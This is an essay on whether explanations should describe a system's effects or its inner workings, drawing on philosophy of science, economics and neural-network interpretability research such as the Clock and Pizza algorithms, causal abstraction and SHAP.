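The mechanists can accept all of this. The peg and the board are parts, and the explanation shows how their shapes and rigidity produce the result, so Putnam leaves out how the parts work internally but not how they work together. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, reports that Kaplan and Craver gave a similar answer in 2020, when they argued that more detail improves an explanation only if it is relevant. Craver had also written that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would be useless to human beings. The peg example therefore shows that an explanation can leave out lower-level details, which the mechanists never denied. But "rigid" describes an effect, and explaining that effect would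 require the atoms.

Under Stephen Yablo's principle of proportionality (1992), a cause should include enough to produce its effect and nothing superfluous. He imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at anything red, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. "Because it was scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, and "because it was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon would have ignored blue. "Because it was red" fits the principle. We can test this by showing the pigeon crimson and blue cards.

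A mechanist can answer that proportionality also applies to descriptions of the pigeon's brain. If a group of cells responds to every shade of red, an explanation that mentions only their response to scarlet is too specific. Proportionality therefore helps us choose how much detail to give, but it doesn't tell us whether to describe effects or workings, or how seeing red leads to pecking.

James Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance gives a more exact reason to omit details. Suppose X affects an outcome E. Other factors Y are irrelevant to E, given X, if changing Y while holding X fixed doesn't change E. For a sorting program, let X be the fact that it meets its specification and Y be the algorithm. Once X is fixed, replacing insertion sort with merge sort doesn't change the list the program returns. The algorithm is therefore irrelevant to the output, and an explanation by effects can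 leave it out.

Replacing the algorithm can still change the number of comparisons, so we have to decide which outcome we want to explain before leaving something out. A mechanist can add that the explanation depends mostly on holding X fixed. Whether the program meets its specification for every list depends on the algorithm, and so does what happens when someone edits one line.

Daniel Dennett defends explanations by effects more broadly. He describes three "stances" we can take to predict a system. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it does what it is designed to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires. We can often predict a chess computer's next move this way by looking for the best move, without knowing anything about its program.

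In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explains why such predictions can describe something real. He uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is off turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are. A five-cell shape called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. On a grid of a million cells, listing every cell takes a million bits, but about 24 bits are enough to give a lone glider's position, direction and phase. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than the complete list.

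If we know a shape is a glider, we can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 squares further along its diagonal. The prediction fails if the glider hits something, and then we can only work out what happens from the rule for individual cells. A mechanist can also say that the glider's motion is a regularity that the rule explains. The two sides can agree about what happens on the grid and still disagree about whether an efficient prediction counts as an explanation.

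### Effects that explain why a thing exists

Effects can also explain why a thing is there, which is a stronger claim than saying what it does. In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Pumping blood is therefore a function of the heart, but thumping is not, since hearts aren't there because they thump.

Christopher Boorse objected to Wright's definition with the example of a scientist who sees a hose leaking poisonous gas, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it knocks people out, and knocking people out is a consequence of the leak. Wright's definition therefore implies that the leak's function is to knock people out, which seems absurd. A common fix to the definition is to require a history of selection, such as generations of animals whose hearts pumped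 well enough for them to reproduce.

Historians and social scientists face the same problem but can't rely on natural selection. G. A. Cohen defended explanations by effects in his 1978 book on Karl Marx's theory of history. As he reads Marx, a society has its economic structure because that structure helps its productive power grow. A future benefit can't cause an earlier event, so Cohen appeals to a fact that holds beforehand, such as the fact that larger factories would lower costs in a particular industry. If factories generally grow larger in industries where this is true, Cohen thinks we can be justified in saying that they grow because growth lowers costs, even before we know how this happens. He compares this to naturalists before Darwin, who could have had good reason to think that useful traits exist because they are useful.

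Jon Elster replied that we need to know the feedback loop through which a benefit keeps its cause in existence. Without knowing it, we can't rule out that something else produces both. For example, an economic boom might make large factories cheaper to run and also make it easier to borrow money for building. Factories would then grow wherever growth lowers costs, but the savings wouldn't cause the growth.

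Cohen agreed that there must be some mechanism. Managers might expand to save money, or firms that stay small might go bankrupt. He and Elster disagreed about whether we must know the mechanism before accepting the explanation. Elster seems right that a regularity alone isn't enough, since we can't infer from it whether plants would stop growing if the savings disappeared. But a historian might find an industry where the savings disappeared while credit stayed cheap. Whether plants there kept growing would be evidence for or against Cohen's explanation, even if nobody knew the mechanism.

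Neuroscientists also use explanations by benefit. According to Hochstein, Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that some models explain a neural circuit by showing that its computation solves a problem especially efficiently. Many different mechanisms could carry out the computation, so the explanation doesn't depend on any one of them. Kaplan and Craver regard these models as abstract mechanistic explanations with limited power. Efficiency explains why a circuit would be worth having, but to explain why the animal has it, we also need a process that favours efficient circuits, such as evolution or learning.

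### Mechanisms that explain nothing

An explanation by workings can explain as little as the dormitive virtue does. In the phlogiston theory of fire, a candle in a sealed jar goes out because the air can hold no more of the phlogiston that the burning candle releases. Unlike the student's reply, the theory describes a part and a process. It also connects burning with rusting and with smelting, in which charcoal supposedly gives phlogiston back to the metal.

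Chemists found that metals get heavier when they burn, although they should have become lighter by losing phlogiston. Some defenders of the theory suggested that phlogiston has negative weight. But if they can choose its weight after the experiment, the theory doesn't predict what the scales will show. Antoine Lavoisier's theory does, because it says that the metal takes up oxygen and gains exactly the weight that the air loses.

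Accounts like this are pseudo-mechanisms, stories about hidden parts that do little to predict or control anything. People often borrow them from the science and technology of their time. The historian Georges Vigarello traces four successive explanations of tiredness in the West: a loss of bodily fluids, poorly stimulated fibres, spent energy and now, in the language of computers, a need to disconnect. The remedies changed too, from replacing fluids to taking tonics, consuming calories and relaxing.

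Pseudo-mechanisms can still be useful because they give researchers something specific to investigate. Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of heat engines while thinking of heat as a kind of fluid, and Rudolf Clausius later dropped the fluid but kept a corrected version of Carnot's result. The idea of phlogiston also had some merit. The chemist Gilbert Lewis observed in 1926 that burning and smelting do involve the transfer of something almost weightless, namely electrons.

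In both cases the observed regularities outlasted the mechanism, which is a good reason to define a thing by its behaviour while we are still confused about it. After Lavoisier, a chemist who had defined fire as the escape of phlogiston would have had to conclude that fire had never existed, while one who had defined it by how it looks and spreads could change her mind about the cause and go on studying the same thing. Gregor Mendel likewise found his laws of inheritance by counting pea plants, without proposing any mechanism for the "factors" that parents pass on.

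### Which questions does the explanation answer?

Craver adopts a test from Woodward that works for both kinds of explanation. A good explanation lets us work out how things would have been different if something else had been different. To apply the test, we can list some changes that matter to us and check whether we can work out a definite result for each from the explanation alone. An explanation that covers only the observation it was invented for just renames that observation.

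| Explanation | A change it covers | A change it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opium has a dormitive virtue | The patient takes it unknowingly | The patient also takes a drug that blocks opiate receptors |
| Morphine binds to opiate receptors | The patient also takes such a drug | The patient has an unusual form of the receptor |
| The peg is too wide for the round hole | The peg is narrower | Someone heats the peg |
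| The shape is a glider | Four more steps pass | Another shape gets in the way |
| Burning releases phlogiston | Someone seals the jar | Someone weighs the burnt metal |

The changes have to be interventions. A barometer helps us predict sunny weather, but pushing its needle to "fair" won't stop the rain. Craver also describes an experiment by Daniel Povinelli in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. They kept doing this after Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap could catch nothing, so their rule, though it worked, didn't seem to include what the trap did.

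The test can't be scored by counting questions, because Balmer's formula alone answers infinitely many, one for each n. We also have to decide which questions matter. A clinician who needs to reverse an opioid overdose has to know about the receptors, but someone who only wants to know whether opium or coffee will make them sleepy does not.

*Evaluating Explanations* proposes a longer list of criteria for explanations of neural networks, which it calls explanatory virtues. It singles out three as the most important for choosing between valid explanations:

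- **Simplicity**, which researchers can measure by description length or by Kolmogorov complexity.
- **Fruitfulness**, the probability that the explanation assigns to data nobody had when they made it.
- **Being hard to vary**, which means that small changes to the explanation make it worse.

Fruitfulness comes closest to Woodward's test but is weaker, because the new data may come from the same conditions as the old. A barometer's readings, for example, can predict the weather correctly for years as long as nobody moves the needle.

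Much of what is wrong with the dormitive virtue is that it is easy to vary. The paper's example of this fault is the Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter misses her daughter. The myth makes a testable prediction, that winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia's seasons refute it. But a storyteller could replace Demeter with another goddess without changing any prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace in an explanation of the seasons. Like Demeter, "dormitive virtue" could be replaced, perhaps with "sleepy essence", without changing what anyone expects of opium.

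The formal definition is less convincing. Let k(E) be the complexity of an explanation E. Then E is hard to vary if no small edit increases

log(probability of the observed data given E) − k(E).

Changing the goddess's name leaves both terms almost the same. Unless the definition rules out ties, the myth could pass.

Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects observations. Suppose the explanation is that two coins always land the same way up. Each coin then has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, and the probability of two heads is also 1/2, instead of the 1/4 expected if the coins were independent. Its co-explanation for two heads is log₂(0.5/0.25), or one bit. Woodward's test would also require finding out whether turning one coin over by hand would turn the other over.

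The test needs to be combined with a limit on length. A record of every calculation that a network performs on an input is a valid explanation by the paper's standards, and the paper calls it the "straightforward explanation". Anyone with a computer could find the effect of changing any weight by repeating the calculation. But the record is a bad explanation, because it is far too long for a person to see which changes matter.

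The paper also accepts only causal-mechanistic explanations as valid, so an explanation that only sorts a network's inputs into groups and gives a typical output for each does not qualify, however well it predicts. Under Woodward's test, that explanation would still explain something, because it answers questions such as how the output changes when an input moves from one group to another.

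## What do the effects leave open about the workings, and the workings about the effects?

Two gearboxes can behave identically in every test and still differ inside. In *Gears vs Behavior*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes two boxes, each with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. One contains three gears and the other five, but turning the cranks the same way turns the wheels the same way.

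### Three gears or five

Suppose the gears stand in a row and each one meshes with the next. Neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so if the number of gears is odd, the last turns the same way as the first. The sizes of the middle gears cancel out. Gears with 20, 30 and 40 teeth turn the wheel at 20/30 × 30/40 = 1/2 the speed of the crank. Gears with 20, 15, 30, 24 and 40 teeth give 20/15 × 15/30 × 30/24 × 24/40, which is also 1/2.

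Wentworth imagines hundreds of teams competing to predict the wheel's rotation from hundreds of thousands of measurements. The winning model is extremely accurate, but nobody can use it to count the gears in the box. A model of the workings, in his sense, makes predictions about the inside of the box that could be wrong even if all its predictions about the wheel were correct, and someone could check them by opening the box.

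Someone who only cares about the wheel may still need to know about the gears. If people turned the crank by hand for all the measurements, the winning model hasn't been tested with a motor attached. A person who has seen the gears can expect the ratio to stay at 1/2 for as long as the teeth hold, although a drawing of the gears doesn't show how long that will be. The box may also have a switch on top that nobody has touched. A look inside might show that the switch separates two gears and would stop the wheel, which no number of measurements with the switch in its usual position could reveal.

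A person might be able to tell the boxes apart without opening them by taking other measurements. Meshing gears usually have a little play between their teeth. Five gears mesh in four places and three gears in two, so a person who reverses the crank may have to turn it further on the five-gear box before the wheel follows. So two mechanisms have "the same behaviour" only in the respects that someone has chosen to compare.

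### The Lucas critique

Wentworth's historical example is the Phillips curve. The economist A. W. Phillips examined almost a century of data and found that unemployment was low when inflation was high. In 1976, Robert Lucas criticized the kind of inference that would take this to mean a government could keep unemployment low by keeping inflation high. Inflation and unemployment were both high for several years that decade.

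Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted the breakdown by modelling the individual people in the economy. A simplified equation captures the idea they shared:

u = u\* − k(π − πᵉ)

Suppose unemployment is normally 5% and falls by half a percentage point for each point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. If people expect 2% inflation and get 6%, unemployment falls to 3%. Once they expect 6%, unemployment returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%. As long as expectations don't change, the data show the curve that Phillips found.

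The central bank's policy was like the untouched switch on the gearbox. Once central banks pursued more inflation, people changed their expectations and the old regularity no longer held. Many economists then began to derive their models from individual decisions. These models explain the economy by its workings, but they describe people only by what they expect and do. The models help only if that description is right, because a wrong theory of how people form expectations could fail as badly as a curve fitted to old data.

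### What behaviour can reveal

Behaviour can still rule out many mechanisms. A gearbox with a heavy flywheel has a kind of memory, because the wheel's speed depends on how fast someone turned the crank a moment ago as well as on how fast they are turning it now. Suppose the measurements show that

P(wheel now | crank now, crank earlier) = P(wheel now | crank now).

If the wheel's speed is conditionally independent of the crank's earlier speed, given the crank's current speed, the box probably has no flywheel, or only one too small to matter.

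Conditional independence can also give evidence about causes. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a bell rings if either coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but when the bell rings, a tail on one means a head on the other. This pattern fits two causes with a common effect, but not a chain in which the first coin affects the bell and the bell affects the second coin. In that chain, the coins would be independent once we knew whether the bell had rung. A chain in the opposite direction would produce the same independence, so we can't use this test to tell the two chains apart.

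Background knowledge can fill some of these gaps. In the nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and found small but clear biases. In 1979, the physicist E. T. Jaynes used the results to work out how one die was misshapen. He knew that 3 is opposite 4, 2 opposite 5 and 1 opposite 6. He guessed that the maker's last cut was the hardest to get even, which would leave one of these pairs of faces slightly closer together or farther apart than the other two. He also reasoned that the hollow pips make the 6 side a little lighter than the 1 side, so 6 should come up more often.

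According to Wentworth, these two flaws accounted for all of the bias, and the 3–4 axis was the uneven one. The six frequencies add up to 1, so only five can vary freely, and Jaynes explained those five with two numbers. Anyone who found the die could check his conclusion with calipers. But the frequencies alone would not have led him to it, because someone who knew nothing about how people make dice could have explained the same rolls with a few specks of lead inside.

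### Moore's result on finite machines

A finite machine has a fixed number of internal states and moves from one to another in response to inputs. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another. For example, a lamp that turns on or off at each press of a button needs only two states, but a lamp with a thousand states could do the same for 999 presses and then stop responding.

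Moore also showed that a limit on the number of states can make a finite experiment sufficient. Suppose a lamp has at most 1,000 states and alternates correctly for 1,000 presses. Counting the start, it has passed through 1,001 states, so it must have visited at least one of them twice. After the second visit it can only repeat what it did after the first, so it will alternate forever. The argument is more complicated for a machine with several buttons, and Moore assumed that every state can be reached from every other. Otherwise, one press might blow a fuse and leave the experimenter unable to try anything else.

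The required experiments quickly become impossible. A device with only 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states, and pressing its button that many times would take about 40 trillion years at a billion presses a second. Even a perfect experiment reveals only the simplest machine that behaves as observed, which may not be the one in the box. For example, a lamp that cycles through four states (off, on, off, on) always behaves the same as the lamp with two.

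### Clock and Pizza

Researchers have proposed more than one mechanism for the same behaviour in trained networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers that add numbers modulo 59, which means that the count returns to 0 after 58, much as the hours on a clock return to 1 after 12. Neel Nanda and others had already found an algorithm for modular addition, now known as Clock, inside a trained network. Zhong and colleagues concluded that some networks use a different algorithm, which they called Pizza.

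Both algorithms start by placing the numbers on a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, the number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

Clock adds the two angles. The network has only the coordinates of the points, so it multiplies and combines them:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

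A similar formula gives the sine. The result for 10 and 3 is 390°, the same angle as 30°, which is the position of 1. The network then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

Pizza instead finds the midpoint between the two points. It lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose angle is half the sum of the two angles. For 10 and 3 this line is at 195°, which is the same line as 15°. The numbers 0 and 1 have the same sum modulo 12, and their midpoint is on this line too. Each answer therefore has its own line, and the points closest to it form two opposite slices of the pizza. The network doubles the midpoint's angle, which gives 30° again, and scores each answer by

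|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.97 for 0 and 1, 0.26 for 10 and 3, and zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7. The midpoint of every opposite pair is the centre, so this circle gives no information about their sums. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was above 90%.

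A user who sees only the final answers cannot tell the Clock and Pizza algorithms apart. Much of the evidence about the workings came from measuring another effect, the scores the networks gave to possible answers. In a network that always mixed information from the two inputs in fixed proportions, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the difference between the inputs, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. After the researchers isolated one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. In a network that had learned how to mix the inputs, the scores showed no such dependence on the difference between them.

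The account of Pizza also explained part of the network by its effects. Zhong and colleagues tried every input and established that this part doubles the angle, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not show how. That paper's answer is that the units together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin strips estimates the area under a curve.

### Are they the same algorithm?

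McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

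The networks do something similar but less exact. On each circle, the correct answer and the numbers near it get high scores. Changing k changes which numbers are near each other, so a wrong answer that scores high on one circle can score low on another. Modulo 59, the number after the correct answer scores 0.99 on a circle with k = 1 but −0.24 on one with k = 17. Its total is about 0.76, compared with 2 for the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles a network needs for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They also replaced the activity of individual units with ideal waves of the kind their theory predicts. Across a wide range of training settings, this usually did not reduce the networks' accuracy.

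In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and concludes that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They compared hundreds of networks and found nearly the same internal shapes in supposed Clock and Pizza networks. They also examined a group of units in a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found that the units' activity formed the same kind of disc as in a Pizza network.

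These are two separate claims. How much detail we include partly determines whether Clock and Pizza count as one algorithm, just as insertion sort and merge sort count as one method if we describe both only as "sorting by comparison". But whether any of these networks computes the exact sum of the angles at the stage where Clock requires it is a question of fact, which another team would need to check. The check is especially important because, as McCracken and colleagues report, an earlier proposal for a universal algorithm extended the Clock idea to other algebraic tasks, but later researchers found a different mechanism in networks trained on one of them.

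### From a program to its behaviour

A program's workings determine its effects, but there is no general procedure for finding out what those effects are. An extensional property of a program is one that depends only on the function the program computes. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

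The proof uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose we had a checker that could determine whether any program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether a program m stops on the input x, we could write a new program that runs m on x, throws away the result, and then sorts the user's list. The new program would sort correctly if and only if m stops on x. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether m stops on x, which contradicts Turing's result.

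The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it allows proofs about particular ones. Insertion sort, for example, keeps a sorted stretch at the left of the list, and each insertion leaves that stretch sorted and one number longer. After the last insertion the stretch is the whole list, so the program sorts every list, which no number of tests could show.

Rice's theorem also requires programs that can run without limit. Dantsin and Wolpert proved a version of it for idealised recurrent networks, which can keep feeding their results back into themselves. But a language model that computes one next token always stops after a fixed number of operations. If it accepts texts of up to 1,000 tokens, someone could in principle try all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of the full length, which is far too many to try in practice.

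### The argument from irreducibility

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay from 2022, argues that studying the inside of an advanced AI system will help little in predicting what it does. Its argument has three steps:

1. An advanced AI system and its environment will probably form a complex system like an ecosystem.
2. Such systems are often computationally irreducible, which means that no simplified model can predict their future state without going through the steps in between.
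3. The most efficient way to predict what the AI system will do is therefore to run it in that environment.

Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without working through every day in between, but ecologists can't do the same for a forest. According to the essay, coarse models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but these predictions will probably be limited in scope. The essay also cites the Human Brain Project, which spent large sums on simulating a brain and, it argues, failed for this reason.

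Facts about a mechanism's inside can be useful even if they can't predict the details. Rule 110, the row of cells described earlier, has no known general shortcut for calculating its rows. But two entries in its table, 001 → 1 and 000 → 0, guarantee that the pattern grows by exactly one cell on the left at every step, so we can say where its left edge will be after a billion steps without running any of them.

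One commenter on the essay made a similar objection, that nobody can predict AlphaZero's individual moves without running it, but someone who roughly understood how it works could predict that it will win. Another objected that irreducibility treats predictability as a yes-or-no question, when some systems are just harder to predict than others. The essay's author replied that predictions based on a system's internal data might fail in an unfamiliar environment. That is a reasonable concern, but it applies to almost every science, and predictions hold up under new conditions much better in some sciences than in others. The argument doesn't settle whether neural networks are more like ecosystems or more like chemical reactions.

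Commenters also questioned the comparison with the brain, because researchers can read and change every number in a network. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that knowing all those numbers doesn't explain how the network works. A model may contain several clusters of parts that do the same thing, or use different procedures for slight variations of one task.

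### Many explanations of one small network

Even with full access to a network, several explanations may remain possible. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough for them to list its possible circuits. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

An even smaller XOR network shows how they tested explanations. It has two hidden units:

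h₁ = a + b
h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, h₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2. It means "a or b" if we count values above 0.5 as "true", but "a and b" if we count only values above 1.5. We can use the other unit to choose between these meanings. That unit is above 0.5 only when both inputs are 1, so it means "a and b". If h₁ means "a or b", the two units together compute "a or b, but not both".

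We can check this reading with an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another. With the inputs 0 and 1, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. Copying h₂ from a run on 1 and 1 changes the output to 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as "false". The algorithm also outputs "false" if we set "a and b" to true. An explanation passes the test perfectly if the network and the algorithm agree after every such intervention.

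Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits that could compute XOR on their own, then for ways to read the circuits' units as logic gates. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for where each might be in the network. Both algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly, with 159 ways to map them onto the network.

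In further experiments, larger networks generally had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These totals overstate how much the explanations differ in their algorithms, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations, and two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection. But the success of both candidate algorithms is harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues add that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They also acknowledge that large language models might behave differently from these toy networks. However, they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes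 handwritten zeros from ones.

In large models, researchers usually can't list the alternatives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a part that appears to retrieve facts about Paris. Even if it does, it may be only one of several mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The interchange test belongs to a theory called causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if we can translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on either have matching results. In the XOR example, the translation compares each unit with 0.5. In larger networks, one variable may be spread over many units, so researchers search for a suitable translation, called an alignment map. They usually allow only linear maps, which roughly means rotating the activations to find directions that match the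 variables.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty without a limit on these maps. Their theorem covers any network and any algorithm that perform the same task, under four further assumptions:

- Someone could number all the possible inputs one by one.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- Some activation of each layer produces each possible output.
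- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm pass perfectly. Roughly, if a layer still identifies the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. The map then performs the computation that we attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another. The task is to name the recipient. With a flexible map, a simple algorithm for this task matched even untrained models, whose weights were random, with 100% accuracy. With a linear map, the match was close to perfect only in a fully trained model. This supports using simple maps, because the match with linear maps improved as the model learned the task.

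The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and Sutter and colleagues compare such a map to extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. The experiments are more troubling, because the researchers measured the match on examples they had not used to find the map.

Limiting the maps to linear ones solves the problem only if networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly and uses in its computation. Small networks trained on artificial tasks seem to contain such variables. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models also encode some information non-linearly, but a model can encode information without using it. Another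 option is to count the map's complexity as part of the explanation, much as surprise accounting does with other details, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh that complexity against accuracy.

### What a result establishes

Since no single test settles how a network works, researchers need to say which claim each result supports. Hu and colleagues propose a series of distinctions for this, which go beyond the one between a part that matters and the role it plays:

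| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read a variable from a network's activity | The information is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Changing a part changes the behaviour | The part matters | What the part does |
| Interventions rule out rival roles | What the part does | How it depends on other parts |
| Changing several parts shows how they depend on each other | How the mechanism is organised | Whether other networks share it |

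Studies of human vision illustrate the first row. Researchers can tell from activity in many visual areas which category of object a person is looking at, but only some of this activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. A brain area can therefore contain information that does not contribute to the behaviour.

An experiment with mice shows how to study the organisation of parts. Before a mouse moves, cells on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Researchers briefly silenced one side, and its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to act. Either side can apparently maintain the plan for the movement alone and restore it in the other. If the researchers had silenced only one side, they might have concluded that it wasn't needed.

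Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across networks, because an algorithm may persist when the parts that carry it out change. One example is the claim that Clock and Pizza are one algorithm. But finding the same pattern in many networks doesn't rule out a second explanation that fits all of them equally well. If both explanations pass every interchange test, researchers need a different kind of test to choose between them.

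## Do interpretability methods describe effects or workings?

A researcher with full access to a network's weights can still end up describing only its effects, because what a method describes depends on the result it produces, not on how much access it requires. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) traces how the field's main question has changed. As networks grew larger, many researchers wanted to know why a model had made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability grew out of a later question about how a model solves a whole class of problems.

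### Explaining one decision by its inputs

Suppose a lender uses a network to score loan applications and lends to anyone who gets at least 35 points. To keep the arithmetic short, the network receives only two facts about each applicant:

| Income | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 20 |
| High | 30 | 60 |

An applicant with a high income and savings gets 60 points, which is 50 more than someone with neither. Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to share a team's winnings among its players, divide these 50 points between the two inputs. To calculate them, we add the inputs one at a time, note how much each one raises the score, and average over every possible order. If income comes first, it raises the score by 20 points and savings raise it by 30. If savings come first, they raise it by 10 and income raises it by 40. The Shapley values are the averages, 30 points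 for income and 20 for savings.

For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum covers every set S of inputs that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are present. With 30 inputs there are more than 500 million such sets for each input, so programs usually estimate the sum. Somebody also has to decide what an absent input means. Here it means a low income or no savings, but it could mean the average applicant's income. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that this formula is the only way to divide a prediction among its inputs that meets certain accuracy and consistency conditions. Their method is called SHAP.

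Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs, so they are the same for any two programs that compute the same function. They can also be the same for an applicant when two models compute different functions. Suppose a second lender's model starts from 10 points and always adds 30 for a high income and 20 for savings. For an applicant with both, the Shapley values are 30 and 20, as they were for the first lender's model. But an applicant with a high income and no savings gets 30 points from the first lender, who refuses the loan, and 40 from the second, who grants it.

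A counterfactual explanation would reveal this difference. It describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, "without your savings, you would not have got the loan" is true of the first lender but not the second. Counterfactual explanations are useful to people who want a different decision next time, but one decision can have many of them. The first lender, for instance, would also have refused someone with savings but a low income.

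A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates a network near a single input. LIME (2016) builds one by running the network on many altered copies of the input, then fitting a model such as a weighted sum to the results, giving the closest copies the most influence. For a network that computes x², the line 6x − 9 is a good surrogate near x = 3. At x = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the network gives 9.61, but at x = 10 the line gives 51 and the network gives 100.

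None of these methods describes the steps inside the network, but they can still expose a bad reason for a decision. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A map of the pixels that most affect the output could reveal this. One method, integrated gradients, makes such a map by using the network's internal weights to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but the map itself relates only inputs to outputs.

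### A decision tree that imitates a network

A simple model can also stand in for the whole network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no checks that ends in a prediction, and in 1996 Craven and Shavlik fitted trees to the predictions of networks that were already trained. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, went further and trained networks to be easy for a small tree to imitate. During training, they minimised

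prediction error + λ × average path length.

The path length is the number of checks the imitating tree makes for an input, and λ sets how much path length matters compared with accuracy. Fitting a tree doesn't produce the gradients training requires, so Wu and colleagues used a second small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights.

The researchers tested the method on hospital records from 11,786 patients with sepsis and 53,236 with HIV, and on recorded speech. The trees agreed with the networks on about 85 to 90% of test cases, though agreement ranged from 81% to 93% depending on the prediction. A sepsis specialist thought the tree for predicting who would need a ventilator was sensible because it checked measures of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital was stranger, with high predicted mortality for some young patients without organ failure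 and low predicted mortality for some young patients with it. This led to hypotheses about variables missing from the data.

All these predictions are yes or no, so whenever the tree disagrees with the network, it gives the opposite answer. It can't explain the network's prediction in those cases, and a doctor can't tell which cases they are without also running the network. For example, the network might not make the odd predictions in the strange tree for hospital deaths, since agreement for this outcome was only 81%, the lowest of all, in a similar network with half as many units. Someone would have to run the network on those patients to find out.

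Even if the tree matched the network's outputs perfectly, it would be faithful only to the network's behaviour, because the penalty doesn't make the network compute its outputs through a series of checks. When one tree imitates a network poorly, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu and Parbhoo, 2019) uses separate trees for groups of inputs that people choose in advance. These trees can describe the outputs better, but they are still faithful only to the network's behaviour.

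### Rudin's objection

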